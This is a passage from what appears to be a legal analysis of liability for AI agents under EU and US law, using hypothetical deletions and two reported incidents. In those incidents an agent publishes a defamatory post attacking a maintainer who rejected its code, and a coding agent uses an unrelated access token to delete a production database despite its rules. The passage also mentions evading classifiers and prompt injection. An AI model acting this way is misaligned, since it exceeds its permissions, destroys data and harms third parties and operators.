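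An attacker can also get a copy of a local classifier and privately test variations of an attack until one passes. Abelson and colleagues wrote in 2021 that someone with access to a model can alter virtually any content to evade it. They were writing mainly about images, but unlimited private attempts also help attackers who use text and commands. A sandbox or a fixed ban on uploading the health folder doesn't depend on a model's output, so a local classifier works better as an addition to such limits than as a replacement.

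False alarms matter less when only the owner sees them. If a local classifier wrongly flags one in 1,000 file reads and an agent reads 200 files a day, the owner gets an unnecessary prompt about every five days. At the same error rate, a scanner that checked the billions of messages people send each day and reported matches to a central authority would produce millions of false reports. A classifier that isn't accurate enough for reporting people can therefore still be useful for deciding when to ask the owner a question.

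Owners could recover some of the lost detection by voluntarily sending the developer individual cases, after seeing exactly what each report contains and removing details such as file names. Few people would probably bother, so the developer would learn about attacks more slowly than with automatic collection. That delay is acceptable for an agent that reads medical files, provided the sandbox and the fixed rules still apply when the classifier misses something.

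## EU law when a user has switched off a safeguard

An owner who turns off an agent's safety layer may have to bear the loss if the agent then destroys files. Claude Code's warning before bypass mode asks the owner to accept responsibility, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability. Such terms will soon protect manufacturers less in the EU. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, so an injured person doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. The person still has to prove a defect, which is harder if the agent had a safeguard and the user switched it off.

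A hypothetical case shows how the rules apply together. In January 2027 a father buys a subscription to a newly launched agent for his home computer. Permission prompts are on by default. He tires of them and turns them off in the settings, after clicking through a warning that he accepts responsibility for whatever the agent does. A week later he asks the agent to free up disk space. It mistakes a folder of 12,000 family photographs for duplicates and permanently deletes it. He has no back-up. A data recovery firm charges him €900 and restores half of the photographs.

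### When and where the Directive applies

The Directive covers products that reach the EU market after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December. Older products stay under its 1985 predecessor (Article 21), which has no separate category for lost data.

Software that changes every week doesn't fit this dividing line well. Article 4(8) defines placing a product on the market as supplying it in the EU for the first time, which happened for Claude Code and Codex long before December 2026. Under recital 40, part of the preamble, an updated product can count as newly placed on the market if the update substantially modifies it, though routine updates presumably don't. No court has decided how to treat an agent that changes through hundreds of small updates, so owners of existing agents may have to wait for the new protection.

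Member states must also write the Directive into national law by 9 December 2026 (Article 22). The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) recorded their progress in late summer.

| Progress | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
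| First steps | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany's parliament scheduled a vote on its product liability bill for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the bill that week (press release, *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The German rules cover apps, AI systems and lost data from 9 December (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*). Austria will probably be late. It consulted on a draft until 12 November, but Januschewsky (2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*) found no government bill in parliament on 4 December.

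If the father lives in a country that misses the deadline for implementing the Directive, he generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. National courts have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can, and he may have a claim against the state for failing to implement it. Both routes are slower and less certain than suing under a national law that implements the Directive.

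### Lost photographs as damage

Article 4(1) lists software among the products covered, and recital 13 extends this to AI systems and to software accessed over a network. The father's agent is a program on his computer and a model on the developer's server. Even if a court treated the server as a service, it would probably count as a "related service" under Article 4(3), because the agent can't work without it. The developer therefore gains little by arguing that the mistake happened in the model and not in the program the father installed.

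Article 6(1)(c) treats the destruction of data as a form of damage in its own right. Recital 20 gives the example of files deleted from a hard drive, and includes the cost of recovering them. The father can therefore claim his €900. If he could have restored the files from a back-up at no cost, he would have had no material loss and could not have claimed for this kind of damage.

The 6,000 photographs the father never gets back are harder to value, because family pictures have almost no market price. Article 6(2) leaves compensation for non-material losses to national law, and Reed Smith expect the rules to keep varying between countries. In some countries he may recover the firm's bill but nothing for the pictures.

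The Directive also excludes data that people use for work, even if they use it privately too (recital 22). If the father had put some of the photographs on his business website, he might lose his claim for those. Physical property is excluded only if it is used exclusively for work. Companies can't claim at all, since Article 5 gives the right to natural persons. Coding agents work mostly on professional data, so much of the damage they can do, such as deleting a company's database, is outside the Directive.

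The Directive also doesn't cover lost money, unless the loss follows from damage that it does cover. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes, and notes that strict liability for agents sold under a company's own brand won't change this. If the father's agent had published the photographs instead of deleting them, he would have to rely on data protection law.

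### Whether an agent without prompts is defective

Under Article 7(1), a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The standard is what the public at large can expect, not what this father hoped for (recital 30). A court must consider all the circumstances, including how the developer presents the product and its foreseeable uses.

Use without prompts is plainly foreseeable, because the developer built the switch and many Claude Code users work in bypass mode. Foreseeable use also includes some misuse, such as a machine operator losing concentration, and a warning can't by itself make a defective product safe (recital 31). The developer therefore can't win just by showing that the father clicked through a warning.

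But foreseeability only means that the court must judge how safe the agent is without prompts. The developer will argue that nobody expects much protection from a mode with a warning that it offers none, and that the father rejected a safer mode. This is a serious argument because Article 7(2)(a) makes the product's presentation and instructions part of the assessment.

The father's best reply is that turning off prompts isn't the same as asking for an agent with no protection against catastrophe. The developer could have sent deleted files to the recycle bin, or kept a prompt for deleting thousands of files at once. Such limits are practical, since Claude Code and Hermes both keep a few by default when ordinary prompts are off. That doesn't settle the case, because Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding a product defective solely because a better one exists.

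The wording of his request would also matter. If he had asked the agent to rename the photographs and it deleted them, few people would call that acceptable in any mode. If he had asked it to free up disk space, he should have expected some deletion, and the dispute would be over how carefully the agent should have checked for duplicates. If he had told it to delete the whole folder, he would have almost no case. No court has decided how much protection an agent must keep when its user has switched off the prompts.

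The result could differ in a mode where a classifier replaces the prompts. Article 7(2)(i) requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so. A classifier that approved the deletion would have failed at that purpose, but a prompt that the father had turned off would not have, because it never ran. A developer that offers to check actions on the user's behalf may therefore face more liability for a bad deletion than one that offers no check. If courts took this too far, they would discourage developers from offering classifiers, which stop many dangerous commands that users approve. Courts can avoid this by expecting a reasonable detection rate rather than perfection.

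### Proving the case

The father has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them (Article 10(1)). If he presents enough to make his claim plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, such as its tests of file deletion and reports from other users (Article 9(1)). The developer can also request evidence from him (Article 9(2)), probably the agent's log and his settings, which would show when he turned the prompts off and what he asked the agent to do.

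The Directive allows several presumptions, all of which the developer may rebut.

| What the father shows | What the court presumes | Article |
|---|---|---|
| The developer failed to disclose evidence the court required | The agent was defective | 10(2)(a) |
| The agent broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | The agent was defective | 10(2)(b) |
| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | The agent was defective | 10(2)(c) |
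| The agent was defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | The defect caused the damage | 10(3) |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both | 10(4) |

The last presumption suits AI well. One example in recital 48 is a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. That claimant doesn't have to prove how hard the explanation would be. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that may make this presumption easier to use, but Reed Smith doubts whether the Directive allows it.

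The presumptions may help less in this case than they seem to. The log probably contains the command that deleted the folder, so cause and effect are clear. The two sides dispute how safe a mode without prompts has to be, and more evidence about the model won't settle that because it is a judgement about a standard.

The developer could also try to show that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover (Article 11(1)(e)). This would be difficult, because developers have published accounts of agents that deleted the wrong things. Finland plans to keep excluding this defence altogether.

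### The father's own fault

If the father proves a defect, the court can still reduce or refuse his compensation because his own fault contributed to the damage (Article 13(2)). The Directive gives no percentages. A court that held him one-third responsible would award him €600 of his €900.

The developer would blame the father for turning off the prompts and never making a back-up. A prompt might not have saved the photographs, since most testers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command despite seeing one, though a father may look harder when his children's pictures are at stake. The missing back-up may be the better argument, because a back-up would have worked whether or not he was paying attention. No court has decided whether turning off prompts or failing to make a back-up counts as fault under the new rules.

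A user who clicks through a warning doesn't waive their claim. Article 15 of the 2024 Product Liability Directive bars any contract term that limits or excludes liability to the injured person, and recital 56 also rules out financial ceilings, so a cap like the one in CrowdStrike's contracts wouldn't bind the user. But the developer can use the click as evidence that the user knew the risk.

If the photographs belonged to the father's sister, who had stored them on his computer, she could claim too, because Article 5 protects anyone who suffers the damage, not only the buyer. The father is a third party to her claim, and under Article 13(1) a third party's act doesn't reduce the developer's liability. If the agent was defective, she could therefore recover in full even though he had switched off the prompts, and the developer would have to try to get some of the money back from him under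 national law. Article 13(1) also applies if an attacker causes the deletion through prompt injection, so the developer can't deduct the attacker's share of the blame from what it owes the father.

### Updates and the developer's control

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product reached the market (Article 11(1)(c)). The developer might argue that its agent was safe until the father changed the setting. A court would probably reject this, because the product he bought included both the switch and the agent's behaviour without prompts.

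The defence is also much narrower for software that the developer keeps updating. Under Article 4(5), a product stays within the manufacturer's control as long as the manufacturer can supply updates. Article 11(2) removes the defence for defects caused by software under that control, including updates, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe. If the agent began to mistake photographs for duplicates after an update in March, the developer couldn't defend itself by saying that the January version had been fine.

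If the developer had released a fix and the father had refused to install it, the developer might not be liable (recital 51), or the court could reduce the father's compensation because he was negligent (recital 55). The Directive doesn't oblige anyone to supply updates, but a developer who fails to supply necessary ones can be liable for the damage that results.

This gives developers a reason to keep the ability to change a product on the user's machine. An owner who values independence may prefer an agent that no company can alter remotely, but that agent's developer has less control and so a better defence when an old version goes wrong.

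### A free open-source agent

In the second version of the case, the father downloads a free agent such as OpenClaw, which runs commands without asking unless he changes its settings. The agent deletes the same folder. Article 2(2) of the Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so he probably has no claim against the project under that law.

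The EU exemption for open-source software depends on both the licence and whether the software is supplied commercially. OpenAI publishes Codex's code but supplies the program as part of its business, so Codex wouldn't qualify. California's exemption from its age signal rules depends on the licence instead, so it would help a large company as much as a volunteer.

A project can lose the exemption even if its software is free. The European Parliament and Council treat the supply as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for the software and the supplier uses that data for anything beyond the software's security, compatibility or interoperability (recital 14). Non-profit organisations are normally outside a business context, which favours OpenClaw's foundation. No court has decided how much corporate support a foundation can accept before its supply becomes commercial.

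The father could look for another defendant. If he had bought a commercial product with the free agent built in, he would have a claim against the company that made it, which is liable for defects in the free part too (recital 15). He might also sue the company whose model proposed the deletion, since recital 36 lets an injured person claim against the maker of a component that is itself a product. But the model's provider would answer that OpenClaw, not the model, ran the command without requiring confirmation, and no court has ruled on such a claim.

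A claimant could still sue under national negligence law, which Article 2(4)(b) does not affect. He would have to prove that a developer owed him a duty of care and was careless, and the licence's disclaimer might count against him.

The exemption is reasonable for volunteers, who couldn't afford to insure every user's computer. But its effect on agents is awkward, because the people who download the agent with the fewest default checks are also the least likely to have anyone to sue. Few of them will have thought about liability when they chose it.

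### An agent the owner has altered

In the third version, the father buys the paid agent, but its code is open and he edits it. He removes a built-in block on deleting large folders and connects a small local model that the developer never tested.

Where product safety rules set a threshold for a substantial modification, Article 4(18) uses that threshold. Otherwise the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment didn't foresee, and it must also change or increase the danger. The father's edits probably qualify. Turning off prompts through the normal settings probably doesn't, because a developer that builds a switch has presumably foreseen its use. Recital 39 is looser and would count any change to a product's risk profile, so a developer could cite it against anyone who turns off a safeguard. No court has decided the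 point, but the recital only helps to interpret the article and can't replace its wording.

Someone who substantially modifies a product can become liable as its manufacturer, but only after putting the modified version on the market or into service (Article 8(2)). Both require commercial activity, so the father doesn't become a manufacturer by modifying the product at home, but a shop that sold computers with his version installed would become one.

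His claim could still fail because the developer can argue that the defect arose after the sale. Article 11(2) doesn't remove that defence, since the developer neither made nor approved the changes. Making it technically possible to connect another model doesn't count as approval (recital 18). He could win if the deletion came from a part of the program he hadn't touched, such as a faulty check for duplicates. The log and a comparison with the original code would then be very important evidence.

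| | Paid agent, prompts off | Free agent from a non-commercial project | Paid agent with altered code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the original developer covered? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Developer's best argument | People expect little protection without prompts | The exemption for non-commercial open-source software | The father's changes caused the loss |
| Other possible defendants | The importer or EU representative of a foreign developer | The model's provider, or a company that sells a product built on the agent | The local model's developer, if it supplied the model commercially |
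| Father's prospects of recovering €900 | Uncertain, with a possible reduction | Poor | Poor, unless an unaltered part failed |

### Rules that shape the defaults

Product liability applies after damage has occurred. Two other EU laws set duties in advance, and the Cyber Resilience Act is the more relevant to an agent's default settings. It covers software as well as devices, and requires manufacturers to sell products in a secure default configuration and provide a way to restore it. The Act's duties to report exploited vulnerabilities and serious incidents began on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission's *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026) announced. The main duties, including the one on defaults, apply from 11 December 2027 under the Act as adopted in 2024.

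Users can change a secure default, so the father could still turn the prompts off, provided the agent shipped in a secure state and he could restore that state. The Act deals more with attacks than with honest mistakes. It gives a developer good reason to ship protection against prompt injection, but it is less clear whether the Act requires a confirmation prompt before an agent deletes duplicates. No court has decided what a secure default means for an agent.

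The two laws will reinforce each other. If an agent doesn't comply with the rule on defaults and a hidden instruction on a web page then makes it erase the photographs, the father can invoke the presumption in Article 10(2)(b) that the product is defective. That presumption probably wouldn't apply in the original case, where nobody attacked the agent. The Cyber Resilience Act also excludes non-commercial open-source software, but it places lighter duties on organisations that support open-source projects meant for commercial use, and OpenClaw's foundation might be one of them.

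The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, does less for the father. It distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system or have one developed and supply it under their own name, from deployers, who use a system under their own authority. A company that gives its staff an agent is a deployer. A person who uses one for purely private purposes has no duties as a deployer, so the father doesn't break the Act by turning off prompts at home.

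The AI Act's most detailed duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them, and deployers must assign competent people to do so. An employer that let an agent reject applicants without human review could breach these duties, whereas an agent that tidies a disk is not normally high-risk. The AI omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, says the package thinned the Act.

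### The Munich ruling on Google's AI summaries

A German court has rejected an argument that agent developers are likely to use, that users can check the output for themselves. The Munich regional court, LG München I (2026), ruled against Google on 28 May over an AI search summary. In January, people who searched for a publishing house together with the German word for a scam were shown a summary that described the publisher as known for dubious practices and for luring customers into subscriptions. The summary mixed up the publisher with other companies, and none of the linked pages made that connection.

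The court treated the summary as Google's own statement, because Google offers the AI and only Google can influence its algorithms. It ordered Google to stop repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The judges accepted that users can do this, but held that being able to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. The summary read as a complete answer and carried no notice that it might be unreliable. The judges added that the summary would be much less useful if people had to check every link.

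That last point fits agents well, because developers sell them on the promise that users needn't supervise each step. It is therefore awkward for a developer to argue afterwards that the user should have read each command. The point is strongest against a developer that recommends a mode for unattended work. It is weaker against the developer of the father's agent, because that developer warned him. The Munich court found that Google's summary lacked such a warning.

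The ruling doesn't support much more than that, because it was an interim injunction to protect a company's reputation, not an award of damages for a defective product. The father also switched off the safeguard himself, whereas the publisher had made no choice. His sister, whose photographs he was storing, is closer to the publisher's position.

Other German courts don't all agree with Munich. On 1 June a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair competition claims over AI search results, reasoning that users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites, according to Grunecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026). Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, is more confident of a trend and lists decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm that agree with Munich. The Hamm case can go to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, whose view would carry more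 weight than any of these. Google said it would appeal the Munich ruling (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026).

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a second liability law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU rules. The directive would have made it easier to sue under national negligence law by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did.

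On 22 October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the withdrawn AI Liability Directive. Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake". Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said that nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative and people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish member of the centre-right, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook, parts of which are not yet in force.

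Kokalari has a point about timing, because courts have not yet applied the new product liability rules and several countries haven't adopted them. But the AI Act mainly sets duties and fines. It gives an injured person no general right to compensation, so more rules of that kind wouldn't compensate anyone for lost photographs.

Van Sparrentak's comparison also doesn't fit the withdrawn proposal. The maker of an exploding charger is strictly liable, and the Product Liability Directive now treats software the same way, but the proposal would still have required a claimant to show fault. Reviving it unchanged therefore wouldn't provide the kind of liability she describes.

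The case for new rules is stronger where the Product Liability Directive doesn't apply. The directive doesn't cover companies' losses, purely financial losses, or harm from a system that its developer is still testing and hasn't supplied to anyone. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), an interview with the Italian Socialist MEP Brando Benifei, lists the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies in an AI supply chain as one of the gaps left by the withdrawal. A freelance photographer who lost a client's pictures would gain more from a revived law than the father would, because the Product Liability Directive excludes data used for work.

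A revived law could also help people sue users. If the father's agent had deleted files on a neighbour's shared drive, the neighbour might claim that the father was negligent in letting it work unsupervised. Under the 2022 proposal, a court could have presumed that a private user's fault caused the damage only if the user had materially interfered with the system's operation, or had been required and able to set its operating conditions and failed to do so. It would have been hard to decide whether turning off prompts in an ordinary settings menu was material interference. With the proposal gone, the neighbour has to prove both fault and causation under national law, and the outcome may differ between member states.

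## Two agent incidents and who answers under US law

The United States has no equivalent of the EU's strict liability directive for software. Most claims over a local agent's mistakes fall under state law, much of which judges developed in cases about machinery, vehicles and employees. Two incidents in 2026 raise the main questions. In February an agent attacked a stranger's reputation, and in April another erased the database of the company using it. Neither appears to have led to a judgment yet.

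### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, free charting software downloaded about 130 million times a month. Coding agents had been sending the project a lot of poor work, so it required every contribution to involve a human who understood the changes. When an agent called MJ Rathbun submitted a change on its own, Shambaugh rejected it. The agent then looked up his past work and personal information and published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as facts. The agent later apologised but kept submitting code to other projects.

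The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their account. The operator had installed OpenClaw on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers, so no one company could see everything the agent did. They told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software and to blog about its work. When it told them about a comment on one of its contributions, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

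A text file described the agent's personality. In it, the agent was a "scientific programming God" with instructions not to back down when it was right. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information, followed by the line "Everything else is fair game." The agent could edit the file, and the operator doesn't know when some of the lines appeared.

The sandbox protected the operator's data but did not protect anyone else. The agent had an account it could publish from, and no permission prompt required a person to read a post first. The rule about not being an asshole was only text in a prompt, like Summer Yue's instruction to her agent. The operator says they did not order the attack or read it before it was published. Afterwards they told the agent to "act more professional" and left it running for six days.

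Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. His main evidence is the agent's activity on GitHub. He found that it had worked day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. A person was therefore probably not typing each command, but the operator could have sent a single instruction at any time.

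### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a login problem. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token in an unrelated file and sent one command, which took nine seconds to erase the live database and the backups stored with it.

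Three companies had set rules or safeguards that might have prevented the deletion.

| Company | Rule or safeguard | Why it didn't prevent the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Project instructions with explicit safety rules | They were text in a prompt, and the agent didn't follow them |
| Cursor | Built-in instructions, and advertised guardrails against commands that could destroy live systems | The agent's command ran anyway |
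| Railway | A 48-hour period to undo deletions made on its website | Deletions through its programming interface took effect at once |

Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete databases. Responding for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens were available, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the job needed. Crane doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands, which could matter a great deal in court.

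When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed and had broken every rule it was given, though one rule it quoted banned destructive Git commands and the deletion wasn't a Git command. This "confession" is good evidence of which rules were in the prompt but not of what caused the deletion, because a model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of why it acted.

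Railway recovered the data within days and extended the 48-hour delay to its programming interface. By then PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup. On the Saturday after the deletion, rental firms had no booking records for customers at the counter, and Crane spent the day rebuilding the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

### Negligence and defamation

Negligence is the most general claim available. The injured person has to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, didn't take reasonable care and so caused harm that the law compensates. American judges sometimes assess reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand, under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the harm.

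Suppose that one in 10,000 deletions through Railway's interface is a mistake that costs a customer $50,000. The expected loss is $5 per deletion, so Railway should delay deletions by 48 hours if the delay costs less than that. These numbers are invented, but Railway could clearly afford the delay, since it already delayed deletions made on its website and extended the delay to the interface within days. PocketOS also had inexpensive precautions available, such as keeping the token off the machine where the agent worked.

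By the same reasoning, using an agent without permission prompts isn't always negligent. There is little to lose if it runs in a container with nothing valuable in it. But if the agent can publish under its own account, the loss falls on strangers who never agreed to the risk. The matplotlib operator could have read each post before it went out.

Shambaugh's injury was to his reputation, however, so his natural claim is defamation. He would have to prove that the post contained a false statement of fact and that the operator was at least careless about its truth. If a court considered him a public figure in this dispute, he would have to prove that the operator knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored that possibility. Calling him insecure is probably opinion, which isn't defamatory, but the invented details might be defamatory. The operator claims not to have read the post, which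 helps rebut a charge of deliberate lying but is close to an admission of carelessness. GitHub, which the agent used to publish the post, is probably immune under Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what others post.

If PocketOS sued for negligence, it would face the economic loss rule, which in most states restricts such claims for purely financial harm, especially between companies that have a contract. Courts haven't settled whether erased data counts as damaged property. The rental firms would find it easiest to sue PocketOS, because they had a contract with it and probably none with Cursor or Railway.

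In a negligence case, the court usually divides the blame by percentage. Suppose a user disables permission prompts, the agent causes $10,000 of damage, and a jury finds the user 55% at fault and the developer 45%. In California the user would receive $4,500. In Texas the user would receive nothing, because a claimant who is more than 50% responsible can't recover damages.

### Product liability when someone removes a safeguard

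A claimant can also argue that the agent is a defective product. Under a common American test, a product's design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk. A product can also be defective if it lacks an adequate warning. An obvious alternative design would prevent the agent from deleting a live database without a confirmation that it can't supply itself. Courts disagree about whether software is a product, though in 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over a chatbot app proceed.

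No American court seems to have ruled on a case involving an AI agent whose user had turned off its permission prompts. New York's highest court has decided several cases about machines with missing or removed safeguards, and these are fairly good analogies.

| Case | What happened | What the court held | Closest equivalent for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robinson v. Reed-Prentice (1980) | An employer cut a hole in a moulding machine's safety gate | The maker wasn't liable for the altered design | An owner edits the code to remove a check |
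| Lopez v. Precision Papers (1986) | A worker used a forklift without its removable overhead guard | The maker could be liable if it had built the forklift for use without the guard | A developer offers a bypass mode |
| Liriano v. Hobart (1998) | An employer removed the guard from a meat grinder | The maker could still have a duty to warn | A developer knows that users disable prompts |
| Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses (1999) | A bus company declined an optional reversing alarm | The maker wasn't liable because the buyer could judge the risk | A developer leaves the sandbox off for users to turn on |

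The Lopez case is the most awkward for developers. The developer designed the bypass mode, documented it and expects people to use it, so a user who turns it on hasn't damaged the product. The developer would also struggle to call this misuse, because in many states misuse defeats a claim completely only if the maker couldn't have foreseen it. A user's decision to disable prompts is more likely to reduce the damages than to defeat the claim.

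The Scarangella case gives developers their best defense. The court asked whether the buyer knew both the product and the missing safety feature well, whether the product was reasonably safe without the feature in some normal uses, and whether the buyer was in a position to weigh the benefits against the risks. An experienced programmer who runs Claude Code in a container meets all three conditions. Someone who has just installed OpenClaw on a family laptop may not know the sandbox exists. A clear warning helps the developer's defense in both cases, but the newcomer still lacks the programmer's expertise.

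These New York cases involved physical injuries. Strict product liability generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses or damage to reputation, so it wouldn't help Shambaugh and probably wouldn't help PocketOS. It also applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, so OpenClaw's volunteers could argue that it doesn't cover a program they gave away.

### Why an AI agent is not an agent in law

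In law, an agent is a person who acts on behalf of someone else, called the principal. An employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer took reasonable care. An AI system isn't a legal person, and the Restatement of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. The rule for employers therefore doesn't make the matplotlib operator liable for what the agent did, and Shambaugh would have to prove that the operator was at fault.

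A court could extend the employer's rule to AI by analogy. That would help people in Shambaugh's position, who can't find out what the operator did wrong, but it would also make careful users pay for accidents they couldn't have prevented. The rule already covers employees who use agents carelessly. If an employee carelessly disables prompts at work and the agent harms a customer, the employer is normally liable for that carelessness.

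Companies can't use the gap to shift responsibility to the software. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for California's legislators, recounts a Canadian case in which Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking. The airline called the chatbot "a separate legal entity", but the tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

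MJ Rathbun's account posted a related argument that a boss can fire a subordinate, while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's prompt. But an operator can also switch the agent off. Shambaugh asked the operator to do that, and the account has since become inactive on GitHub.

### Licences and terms of service

OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability, and commercial terms of service often cap what a customer can recover, for instance at the fees paid over the previous year. American courts enforce such terms between businesses much more readily than EU law allows them against injured consumers. If PocketOS had paid a supplier $2,000 in a year and lost $100,000, such a cap would limit its recovery to 2% of the loss.

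Courts make exceptions, such as the one for gross negligence that could help Delta against CrowdStrike. Some also refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms, though that argument is harder for a company to make than for a consumer. A specific promise can survive a general disclaimer. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation as saying its guardrails can stop commands that would destroy live systems. PocketOS could argue that it relied on this statement, and Cursor could answer that "can" isn't a guarantee or that the contract replaced earlier statements.

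None of these terms bind Shambaugh, because he never accepted them. A licence can protect OpenClaw's developers against claims by the operator, but it doesn't stop a stranger from suing the developers or the operator. A user who clicks through a warning before entering bypass mode can't waive the claims of other people whose files the agent deletes.

### California's AB 316

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The ban took effect on 1 January 2026, and the law firm Baker Botts calls it narrow but targeted.

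The law creates no new right to compensation, so a claimant still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other recognised wrong. The Office of Senate Floor Analyses knew of no defendant who had won by blaming an AI's autonomy. The business groups TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about how an AI behaved. The final text therefore lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of any other person or entity.

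The main defense still open to a developer is that the harm was unforeseeable. It can argue, for example, that nobody could have expected an agent to erase a live database while fixing a login problem in a test system. That argument relies on much the same facts as a defense the developer can't use, that the agent acted by itself, so courts will have to decide how to distinguish the two. Each published incident makes the foreseeability defense harder to win.

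The law also lets people and companies blame one another but not the AI, so they have to divide the whole loss among themselves. If California law applied to the matplotlib case, the operator couldn't assign a share of the fault to MJ Rathbun, which isn't a person, but could try to assign one to OpenClaw's developers or a model provider. A developer could likewise point to a user's decision to turn off permission prompts, and the user could reply that the developer should have kept a final check on destructive commands.

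### Federal policy in late 2026

The Trump administration wants to rely mostly on existing law to assign liability for AI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "creators are liable for what they build and generate". Existing law doesn't impose liability that broad. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warns that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human "and yet no one could be liable under current law". Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, expects the administration's approach to cause conflicts over who pays.

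Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, also thinks it is too early for new legislation. At a Reuters event on 25 September, he rejected the idea that agents are independent actors. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks, "Oh, what do we do about the tool?" Businesses using agents can't abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong, he said, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026).

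Ferguson has been more cautious about penalising toolmakers. In *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*, Zweifel-Keegan recalls Ferguson's 2024 dissent from a settlement with Rytr, whose writing tool could generate fake reviews. Ferguson objected to penalising a developer because others might misuse a general-purpose tool, and stressed that an unfair practice must cause substantial injury that consumers can't avoid. A developer could use that requirement against a user who had turned off a clearly explained safeguard, but it would help less if the developer had described the remaining protection misleadingly.

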